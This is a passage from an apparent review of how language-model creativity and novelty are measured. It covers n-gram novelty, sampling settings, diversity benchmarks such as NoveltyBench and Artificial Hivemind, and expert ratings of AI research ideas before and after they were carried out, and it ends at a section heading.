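Post-training is any training after the base model's, including instruction tuning. Lu and colleagues found that training on human feedback lowered the Creativity Index by about 30% on average, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues, in the first version of their study, found that n-gram novelty rose with post-training. Padmakumar and colleagues suggested that the results differed because Lu and colleagues compared outputs with a general web collection, while they used the models' own training data.

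A different corpus would reverse the novelty ranking of two versions of a model only if it affected their scores unequally. Suppose 60 of every 100 word sequences in a base model's text occur in its training data, but 15 of those come from obscure pages that the web collection lacks. Only 50 of every 100 sequences in the tuned model's text occur in the training data, but because it uses more stock phrases, all 50 also occur in the web collection. The tuned model's n-gram novelty is therefore 50% against either corpus, while the base model's rises from 40% against the training data to 55% against the web collection.

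The studies differ in more than their corpora. OLMo's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Lu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a related method, and used longer texts and a different formula. Comparing both teams' texts against both corpora would show how much of the conflict is due to the choice of corpus.

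The revised study may disagree less with Lu and colleagues' result. The first version reported that post-training improved both quality and n-gram novelty, but the revision attributes the benefit to better quality. If most of the benefit is in quality, a tuned model can have a higher combined score even if its n-gram novelty stays the same or falls slightly. This would be compatible with Lu and colleagues' result, because the Creativity Index doesn't include quality.

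### Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make a model's wording less familiar. When Padmakumar and colleagues did this for the base version of OLMo-7B, the combined score rose and then fell. The best temperature differed by task, so they recommend tuning it for each use.

The combined score is near zero both for a model that copies its training text, which has almost no novelty, and for a model that writes gibberish, which has almost no quality. Any setting that moves a model from one extreme to the other must therefore produce a peak somewhere in between. Because the formula guarantees a peak, only its location and height are informative.

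Two other common settings restrict which tokens the model may choose. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Merrill and colleagues found that both made Pythia 12B's text more familiar. The average known run was 6.2 tokens with no restriction, 8.2 when the model chose among the 160 most likely tokens, 11.3 when it chose among 20, and 15.0 with top-*p* set to 0.85. These averages are sensitive to a few long copied passages. The team also did not grade quality, so we can't tell whether the restrictions improved the text enough to justify the loss of novelty.

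McCoy and colleagues found that every gain in the text's novelty from decoding lowered its quality, but they measured quality by perplexity. Raising the temperature increases perplexity almost by definition, because it makes the model choose less predictable words. GPT-4o's grades are a better test of the trade-off because they don't measure predictability directly.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) examines how temperature, model size, release date and reasoning affect performance on MacGyver puzzles, research ideas and creative writing. It assesses novelty, diversity and task fulfilment separately, so readers can see which of them each factor changes.

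### Asking for something new

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried three kinds of prompt. For the base model, they replaced the five random examples with five from the top tenth of a held-out set, ranked by combined score. With 5-grams, this raised the model's score by 0.05 on poetry and 0.03 on puzzles but made almost no difference on stories.

One option was to ask the instruction-tuned model for rare, high-quality answers. The researchers also tried denial prompting, a technique first used on programming problems. The model answers once, GPT-4o lists the main concepts in the answer, and the model must then answer again without using them. For a story, these concepts might be a theme or the way a character changes. The researchers ran three rounds.

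Both methods made the tuned model's stories more novel but worse. Denial prompting raised the share of unseen 6-grams from 68% to 73% and lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74. On poetry, both methods raised the share from 87% to 90% and lowered quality from 0.62 to 0.59. On puzzles, quality fell from 0.62 to about 0.55 with either method, and n-gram novelty also fell, probably because some answers degenerated. A practical problem can be left without a good solution when the obvious tools or steps are banned, while a poet can usually find another image.

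The novel examples raised n-gram novelty and also slightly raised average quality, from 0.39 to 0.41 on poetry and from 0.46 to 0.48 on puzzles. These results don't fit the original paper's summary, which describes all these methods as trading quality for novelty. Selecting examples by combined score may have given the model answers to imitate that were better as well as more unusual. The gains were small compared with those from instruction tuning, which raised the poetry score by 0.34.

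### Whether the trade-off comes from the models or the scores

At the extremes, the trade-off between novelty and quality follows from their definitions, since gibberish is low in quality and a perfect copy has no novelty. Quality instructions that reward grammar and coherence also rule out many unseen word sequences, and even an inventive model can't avoid these limits.

The length of the n-grams also affects which balance of novelty and quality appears best, because the harmonic mean responds mostly to the lower of its two inputs. For small changes, a gain in novelty (*n*) raises the score (*q*/*n*)² times as much as an equal gain in quality (*q*). This ratio is 16 when novelty is 0.2 and quality is 0.8, and 1 when both are 0.8. Short n-grams give low novelty values, so the combined score mostly reflects novelty, while longer n-grams give quality more influence.

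Suppose a higher temperature lowers quality from 0.75 to 0.55. It also raises the share of unseen 4-grams from 0.20 to 0.30 and the share of unseen 6-grams from 0.65 to 0.75. The harmonic mean of quality and novelty then rises from 0.32 to 0.39 if novelty is measured with 4-grams, but falls from 0.70 to 0.63 if it is measured with 6-grams. A researcher looking at the same outputs would therefore recommend the higher temperature when using 4-grams and the lower one when using 6-grams.

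Something similar happened in Padmakumar and colleagues' data, where the best tenth of Pythia 12B's stories scored 0.12 higher than the best tenth of the reference stories with 4-grams but 0.06 lower with 6-grams. A conclusion that holds at all three n-gram lengths, such as the tuned OLMo's shortfall on puzzles, is therefore much safer than one that depends on a single length.

Text can score high on both novelty and quality. The reference solutions to the puzzles had a quality of 0.91 and 60% unseen 5-grams, while the tuned OLMo reached 0.62 and 56%. Because the reference solutions scored higher on both, OLMo's results reflect a limit of that model. Instruction tuning had already raised both of its scores, which a fixed trade-off between them would not allow.

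A researcher could also separate the two explanations by keeping the same outputs and replacing the n-gram search with the embedding search from *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, which calibrates its results against human text. If a higher temperature lowered quality without increasing this kind of novelty, the apparent trade-off would reflect worse wording of familiar ideas.

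Saakyan and colleagues found that unfamiliar wording fitted its context less well than familiar wording in the open models' passages but not in the human ones, which is some evidence that the problem is specific to models. The n-gram measure and the expert readers were the same for both, so they can't easily explain the difference. Editing might explain it, because the *New Yorker* stories' writers and editors had a chance to cut phrases that didn't work, while the models' passages had no such revision.

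## Novelty across many answers to the same request

The combined score grades each output separately, so a model could do well by writing one good, unusual story and repeating it to everyone who asks. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023, and all five answers they print recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars.

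Set-level diversity is how much answers to the same request differ from one another. Tests of single answers are poor at detecting low set-level diversity, and scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) did not predict it.

### How to score a group of answers

The most common score is the mean pairwise distance between answers, calculated as in the DAT but with whole answers instead of words. Some papers report the mean similarity instead, which is one minus this distance.

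The average distance between pairs of answers doesn't show how the answers are spread. Suppose nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth is at a distance of 1 from each of them. Nine of the 45 pairs then have a distance of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.2. Ten light rewordings of one idea, each at a distance of 0.2 from the others, have the same average, although only the first group contains a second idea.

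Researchers can instead sort the answers into clusters that amount to the same answer and count the clusters. If the clusters differ greatly in size, an effective number is more informative. With *p*ᵢ as the share of answers in cluster *i*:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Two equal clusters give an effective number of 2, while a split of nine to one gives 1.4.

Both methods compare a model's answers only with each other, so they don't measure novelty. Novelty can be measured by comparing the answers with a specified set of answers from other models or people.

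### Counting answers that a user would tell apart

NoveltyBench counts clusters, so despite its name it measures set-level diversity. It has 1,100 prompts that should draw varied answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to do the same. To sort answers into clusters of equivalent answers, the software compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing cluster in turn. The answer joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

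A second score, utility, adds quality. It assumes that a user who has just read an answer asks for another with probability *p*, which the researchers set at 0.8. For *k* answers with quality scores *u*ᵢ from 1 to 10:

utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ᵏ) × Σ *p*^(*i*−1) × *u*ᵢ, counting only answers that start a new cluster

Suppose three answers have quality scores of 8, 7 and 6, and the second repeats the first. Their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, but the second answer scores zero because it is a repeat, so the utility is (8 + 3.84)/2.44, or 4.9. If all three had been different, the utility would have been 7.1.

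Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt from 20 models at a temperature of 1. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Ten copies of one perfect answer would have a NoveltyBench utility of 2.2, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained very little from its later answers. Smaller models usually gave more different answers than larger ones from the same developer. Part of that variety was poor text, since Llama 3.2 1B gave twice as many different answers as the 405B model but had a lower utility. Gemma 2 2B did better than the larger Gemma 2 model on both number of different answers and utility. In a wider set of models, Schapiro and colleagues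 found a correlation of −0.32 between NoveltyBench utility and results on the MMLU-Pro exam.

The classifier's accuracy on 100 unseen pairs is 79% according to the paper's main text and 71% according to its appendix. If it wrongly labeled one in five equivalent pairs as different, at random, ten versions of a single idea would count as about two different answers on average. Small gaps between models near the bottom of the range therefore mean little.

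Whether a model should vary its answers at all is also debatable. A person asked ten times to name the best car will probably name the same one each time, and answers vary only across a group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users may want consistency for some requests, especially in medicine or law. The argument for comparing a model with a group rather than with one person is that one model answers millions of people.

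### Repetition within and between models

Asking several models the same thing would add variety if the models tended to answer differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They chose 100 of these requests and collected 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models, at temperature 1 and top-*p* 0.9. They describe 25 of the models in detail.

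In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" in descriptions of a phone case. Two versions of Qwen gave identical mottos for a self-help page, but they come from the same developer, so the match is weak evidence about unrelated models.

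For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers from the 1,250 that the 25 models had given. These 50 came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these figures lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues give one reference point, the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that because they share a topic, a format and some vocabulary.

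Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original answers of 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase diversity. So the models do repeat themselves, but their same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 only two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, a much smaller excess than the original comparison suggests.

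The count of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If answers did not differ systematically by model, a random 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between the two extremes, and nobody knows what count 25 human writers would have produced.

The teams also disagree about the study's best-known example, answers to "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each answer from the 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. This corrects the original description, but an even stronger preference for one metaphor does not suggest that the models are more varied.

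Newer models are no better by the original measure. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. The dispute lacks a set of human answers for comparison, which matters particularly because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

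### People's answers to the same tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people using creativity tests instead of everyday requests. They gave the Alternative Uses Task, forward flow and the Divergent Association Task to 102 online participants and 22 models. For the main comparison, they kept seven models, each from a different developer.

For each test item, the researchers joined all of a participant's answers into one string, converted it to an embedding and measured its distance from every other participant's embedding. The table shows these distances beside the average originality scores, which are also based on semantic distances. On the AUT, for example, originality is scored by the distance between the object and each suggested use.

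| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Models' originality | People's originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Forward flow | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAT | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The models' originality scores were close to or slightly above people's on two of the three tests, but the models' answers resembled each other far more than people's answers did. The gaps in variety were between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations.

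Similar phrasing could have made the models look more alike than their ideas were. Wenger and Kenett reworded the AUT prompt until the models' answers were about as short as people's, then repeated the comparison with one-word answers only. The gap shrank but remained, with models scoring 0.71 and people 0.85. The DAT and forward flow are stronger evidence because both models and people answer with a list of single words, so phrasing can't affect the result.

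The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻⁸⁰, overstate the certainty. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model belongs to six of them, so the distances are not independent. The gaps are large and appear on all three tests, which is better evidence for the result. Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants with people who took the tests before chatbots were common, and found roughly similar variety in the two groups.

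Five Llama models from Meta differed from each other on the AUT about as much (0.441) as models from unrelated developers did (0.445). Choosing a different company's chatbot may therefore add little variety.

### Writing with a model's help

If models resemble each other, people who take ideas from them may become more alike too. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser studied this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). According to Wenger and Kenett's summary of the experiment, people who wrote with help from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than people who worked alone, but the assisted stories were more similar to each other.

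Both results can hold at once. Suppose 100 writers each invent a different plot, with an average rating of 3 out of 5. A model then gives each writer one of the same five plots, all rated 4. The average rating rises by one point, but the number of different plots falls from 100 to 5. A reader who sees only one story cannot notice the loss, and no single writer has a reason to refuse the help.

Later findings are mostly similar. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that people who wrote with an instruction-tuned model produced less varied content. Wenger and Kenett cite similar findings for survey responses, research ideas and art. They also describe a comparison of college essays in which essays by GPT models contributed fewer new ideas than essays by people. This comparison is weaker support because the models wrote their essays alone, so no student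 could change or reject a suggestion.

These experiments typically involve a single model. Wenger and Kenett's results make it less likely that writers' work would stay varied if they used different models, although the study tested models on their own, not people working with them. How a tool distributes ideas could matter more. A tool that keeps a record of its earlier suggestions could give each writer a different plot, whereas one that starts afresh with every user will keep repeating its most common suggestions.

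### Which parts of a story are new

*GENIE* scores each feature of a story separately to show whether a group of stories shares a plot, a setting or only a tone, which a single score for the group can't show.

The researchers first asked GPT-4.1 ten times which features matter in creative writing and grouped its replies. They kept six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each of 50 story prompts, a smaller model wrote questions that any story on that prompt should answer, such as where it takes place. It wrote them without seeing the list of features, so that they would suit the prompt, and then assigned each question to one feature. Of the 1,032 questions, 369 concern plot and 79 concern perspective.

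A question's score is the average difference between a story's answer and the answers from the population of 3,404 stories by 21 models. For story *d* and question *q*, with *N* population stories:

novelty(*d*, *q*) = 1/*N* × Σ (1 − similarity of *d*'s answer to each population story's answer)

A feature's score is the average over its questions. Suppose a story set in a market on the moon is compared with a population of four stories. If the dissimilarities for "Where does it take place?" are 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.3, the story scores 0.75 on that question. If it scores 0.25 on a question about the period, its novelty for setting is 0.5. Answers such as "unspecified" don't count, because a vague story would otherwise look new. The researchers report the six feature scores as a list, or vector, without adding them up.

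To test the method, the researchers took 100 stories by instruction-tuned models and had a language model change one feature at a time, such as where the story takes place. They made three versions per feature, and also paraphrased each story three times without changing its content. A good measure of content should change when a feature is edited but not when the story is paraphrased. The table shows how much each measure changed, in standard deviations.

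| Change | GENIE | Embedding distance | Compression ratio | Creativity Index | NoveltyBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | −0.19 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
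| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

The Creativity Index, which was computed here against the population's stories instead of the web, rose more after a paraphrase than after a new plot. The compression ratio, which measures how much repeated wording a file-compression program can find, also rose more after a paraphrase. The NoveltyBench classifier reacted more to paraphrases than to any edit, but its designers had trained it on short answers, not stories. Embedding distance performed best of the older measures and passed the researchers' statistical test for ignoring paraphrases, but a paraphrase still changed it twice as much as a new plot did.

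Another measure, a model trained to predict which of two stories readers prefer, gave stories lower scores after every kind of edit. The researchers found some of the edits contrived, such as one that had a group of canned goods retell the story, so the lower scores probably reflected quality.

The test somewhat favours *GENIE*. The same small model wrote *GENIE*'s questions and made the edits, and each edit changed one of the six features that *GENIE* was built to detect. Human writers might produce kinds of novelty that these features don't cover. The features also overlap, since annotators found that edits to plot, perspective or social atmosphere often changed other parts of the story. When the model edited the characters or the style, another feature's score changed more than the edited feature's.

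### Why tuned models converge

Much of the narrowing happens after pretraining. Instruction tuning cut the number of different words in models' DAT lists by about two-thirds. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model's output less varied than supervised fine-tuning does.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Developers often show a model one good answer to each prompt, or reward one above the others, even when several are equally good, so the model learns to favour that answer.

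Another explanation concerns the people who rate answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which raters prefer familiar text to less usual alternatives. A small bias of this sort can have a large effect. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, developers maximise reward but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength *β*. If raters add a bonus of *α* times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, then for equally good answers:

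new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*)

Suppose *α* equals *β* and three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. These become 78%, 20% and 2%, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5 for whole answers instead of single tokens.

This could also help explain why models from different developers converge. Suppose a second model starts at 50%, 35% and 15% for the same three answers, because it learned from similar web pages. The chance that the two models give the same answer rises from 42% before tuning to 56% after, although neither developer copied the other. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as further causes, but they can't test either because the companies don't publish the details.

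The remedy for lost diversity depends on its cause. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for diversity, cites evidence that the loss can lie in the post-training data and the model's weights, as well as in how software samples from the model. Jiang and colleagues tried min-*p* sampling, which varies its cut-off for unlikely tokens with the model's confidence, but most pairs of answers remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as concluding that the solution must come from training. Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, more cautiously treats training as one part of a broader approach. The min-*p* experiment can't show that the solution must come from training, because Schaeffer and colleagues report that human ratings collected by the method's own inventors show no gain in diversity.

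### Prompts that widen the range

Asking for creativity has a limited effect. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the AUT rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised it slightly, to 0.49.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so some of the extra spread may come from the same ideas in different words.

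Showing a model its previous answers works better. When Zhang and colleagues kept each answer in the conversation and asked for a different one, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave roughly as many different answers as the eight people who wrote the human baseline. Those eight also created the benchmark and all worked or studied at one university, so a broader group might have varied more. Still, the result shows that the models can produce other answers but rarely do when each request starts a new conversation.

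Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues proposed a related technique called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Software then picks one answer at random according to the stated probabilities. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but asking for a range of jokes brings out the variety it learned before tuning.

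Independent tests are less encouraging. *GENIE* applied verbalized sampling to five open models and found that novelty rose for five of the six features, but by at most 0.04, whereas editing a story's perspective raised it by 0.35. Even this small gain is hard to interpret because the stories were only about 100 words long, while those in the population averaged nearly 500. Asking for a story different from the previous one raised novelty for the same five features by up to 0.03 without shortening the stories.

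The probabilities in verbalized sampling may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, adding probabilities to the plain request raised the coverage score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92% to 94% but lowered GPT-4o's from 93% to 87%. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, GPT-4o reached only 78%.

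## Expert ratings of research ideas, before and after execution

Research proposals are harder to compare automatically than stories. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether a method is new or an old one renamed, and even a new method may not work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) therefore asked experts to rate proposals written by people and by a language model. They later had other researchers carry out some of the ideas and asked a second panel to rate the results.

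### How the comparison worked

Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, mostly doctoral students, each wrote one proposal for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the best five. Seventy-nine reviewers rated the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. All the proposals concerned prompting, finding better ways to instruct a language model, because such projects take few resources to test. They covered seven topics, including coding, factuality and social bias.

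Each writer chose a topic, and the researchers matched the proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic. The writers and the model followed the same template, with sections such as motivation, method and experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

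The AI proposals came from a pipeline built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024:

1. The model searches for up to 120 papers on the topic and scores them for relevance.
2. It writes 4,000 short "seed ideas" per topic. It sees the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them, and half the time it also sees ten of the papers.
3. Software drops every seed idea whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one. About 200 of the 4,000 remain, or 5%.
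4. The model expands these into full proposals and discards about 1% as impractical or equivalent to a paper it has found.
5. It compares the proposals in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins go to the reviewers.

Even the 5% figure may be too high. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both prompt a model to consider several answers at once and weight them, but they counted as two ideas because their similarity of 0.77 was too low to mark them as duplicates.

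The first author also hand-picked a second set of 49 AI proposals from the same pool, 17 of which were already in the first set.

The study compared a model's selected ideas with fairly typical ideas from experts. The pipeline could choose from about 200 ideas per topic, while each expert submitted one. Of the 49 experts, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the experts ranked their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

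### Novelty and feasibility scores

Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on five criteria. For novelty, a 5 meant the idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, a 6 meant it probably differed enough, and an 8 meant it differed in major ways from all existing ideas. The novelty criterion also covered whether the idea "brings fresh insights", so the score includes some judgement of value as well as difference from earlier work.

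The table gives the average over all reviews. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the human ideas.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by the first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

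The AI ideas' lead of 0.80 on novelty is a little under half a standard deviation. It remained significant when the researchers averaged each idea's review scores before testing, and when they compared the scores that the same reviewer gave to AI and human ideas. But for the ideas that the model had ranked, the lead on excitement was no longer significant after averaging by idea (*p* = 0.08).

The feasibility gap of 0.27 was not significant by any of these tests. In the within-reviewer comparison, which best accounts for some reviewers scoring more strictly than others, the gap was 0.29 (*p* = 0.36). Later papers sometimes treat the gap as established. For example, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites the study for the claim that model ideas are "often less feasible".

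The reviewers' comments partly support that claim. They complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or needed too many resources. One proposal required further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, which few academic laboratories could afford. Reviewers described the human ideas as more practical but often incremental. Across all reviews, however, more novel ideas were not generally rated less feasible (the correlation was only −0.07).

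### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other group's scores gave the same classification. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66.0% of the time at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% on papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. Language models agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

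By a rough calculation from the published figures, most of the variation in ideas' average scores for novelty alone also came from disagreement among reviewers. Individual novelty scores for human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.79, and each idea had 2.43 reviews on average. If all the ideas had been equally novel and reviewers had differed only by chance, the ideas' average scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.79/√2.43, or 1.15, compared with the actual 1.26. For the AI ideas that the first author picked, the actual figure was 1.07, slightly less than the 1.11 expected from chance.

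The comparison between groups can still be sound, because averaging more than 100 reviews per group cancels out much of the disagreement among reviewers. The study gives good evidence that reviewers found the AI ideas more novel as a group, but little evidence about which individual ideas were novel.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning its source. They had three months, worked an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

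The table compares the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after execution. The last column shows how much further the AI ideas fell than the human ones.

| Score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
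| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, though the evidence was weakest for novelty (*p* = 0.025). Reviewers forecast effectiveness in the first round and assessed it from experimental results in the second. On average, the forecasts were almost exactly right for the human ideas and nearly two points too high for the AI ideas.

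After execution, the human ideas led on all four scores, reversing the AI ideas' earlier lead. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers averaged each project's reviews. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. The second test is less reliable because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. Neither group did well in absolute terms, since an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference.

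The AI ideas seem to have lost their lead in novelty after execution. They scored 0.17 points lower than the human ideas (*p* = 0.586), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The sample was too small to determine which group was ahead, but an AI lead as large as the 0.80 points in the first study looks unlikely.

### Why the AI ideas' scores fell

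The people who carried out the ideas could have made them worse by changing them. They were allowed to change experimental details but not the method itself, and the researchers checked every proposed change. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1, mostly to datasets, models, metrics and prompt wording. For example, one person replaced the older type of language model specified in a human idea with a modern one.

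The one clear difference was that, to save time and money, the executors replaced planned evaluations by people with automatic ones for six AI ideas but no human ideas. A reviewer of the proposal for "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" had praised its planned analysis with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the extra fall in novelty grew slightly, from 1.04 to 1.10.

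Less careful work on the AI ideas is also an unlikely explanation. Executors spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, but reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score and found the papers about equally faithful to the original proposals. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning in research papers as a graph, describes the study as having ruled out the executors' changes as the cause and attributed the problem to the ideas and to how people judge them.

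Part of the fall could instead be due to luck. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had received unusually high scores in the first. Their expected effectiveness averaged 6.00, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for all the human ideas. The AI lead on this score was therefore 1.17 points among the executed ideas but only 0.4 to 0.5 points among all the ideas in the first study.

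Because the ratings were so noisy, a new panel would probably have scored those AI ideas lower even if nobody had carried them out. This could account for up to 0.8 points of the extra fall in effectiveness. It explains little of the fall in novelty, because the AI lead in novelty was similar among the executed ideas (0.87) and in the whole study (0.76 or 0.92, depending on the set of AI ideas).

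A more serious possibility for novelty is that disappointing results influenced the reviewers. Whether a method differs from earlier ones does not depend on whether it works. Yet ideas that lost more on effectiveness also tended to lose more on novelty, with a correlation of 0.43 between the two changes. Changes in novelty correlated more strongly with changes in excitement (0.74) and overall score (0.81). These correlations combine AI and human ideas, so they would be somewhat positive just because the AI ideas fell on every score.

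The review form may have led reviewers to mix novelty with effectiveness. In the first study, an 8 for novelty required major differences from existing ideas. In the second, it also required insights or approaches that "significantly advance the topic in a meaningful way". A reviewer who followed this wording would have had to give a lower novelty score to a highly unusual method that did not work. The fall in the novelty score may therefore partly reflect poor results.

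The cutoff date for existing work also changed. Reviewers were asked to count papers that had appeared online before July 2024 on the first form, and before December 2024 on the second. The newer papers could have made some ideas look less original. But the human ideas' novelty score hardly moved, so the later cutoff would explain the result only if the newer papers overlapped more with the AI ideas than with the human ones.

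Reviewers can also judge novelty more fairly from a finished paper than from a proposal. A vague step such as "combine the perspectives" may sound new in a proposal but turn out to be a familiar technique once someone writes the prompt. Researchers could separate this effect from the influence of results by asking reviewers to rate the full method before showing them the experiments.

Ideas' novelty scores before execution were almost uncorrelated with their scores afterwards (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones). The correlation would probably have been low even if execution had changed nothing, because there were so few ideas and reviewers disagreed so much. Still, using the first scores to choose which of these projects to fund would not have led to more novel papers.

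### Expert votes on newer models' proposals

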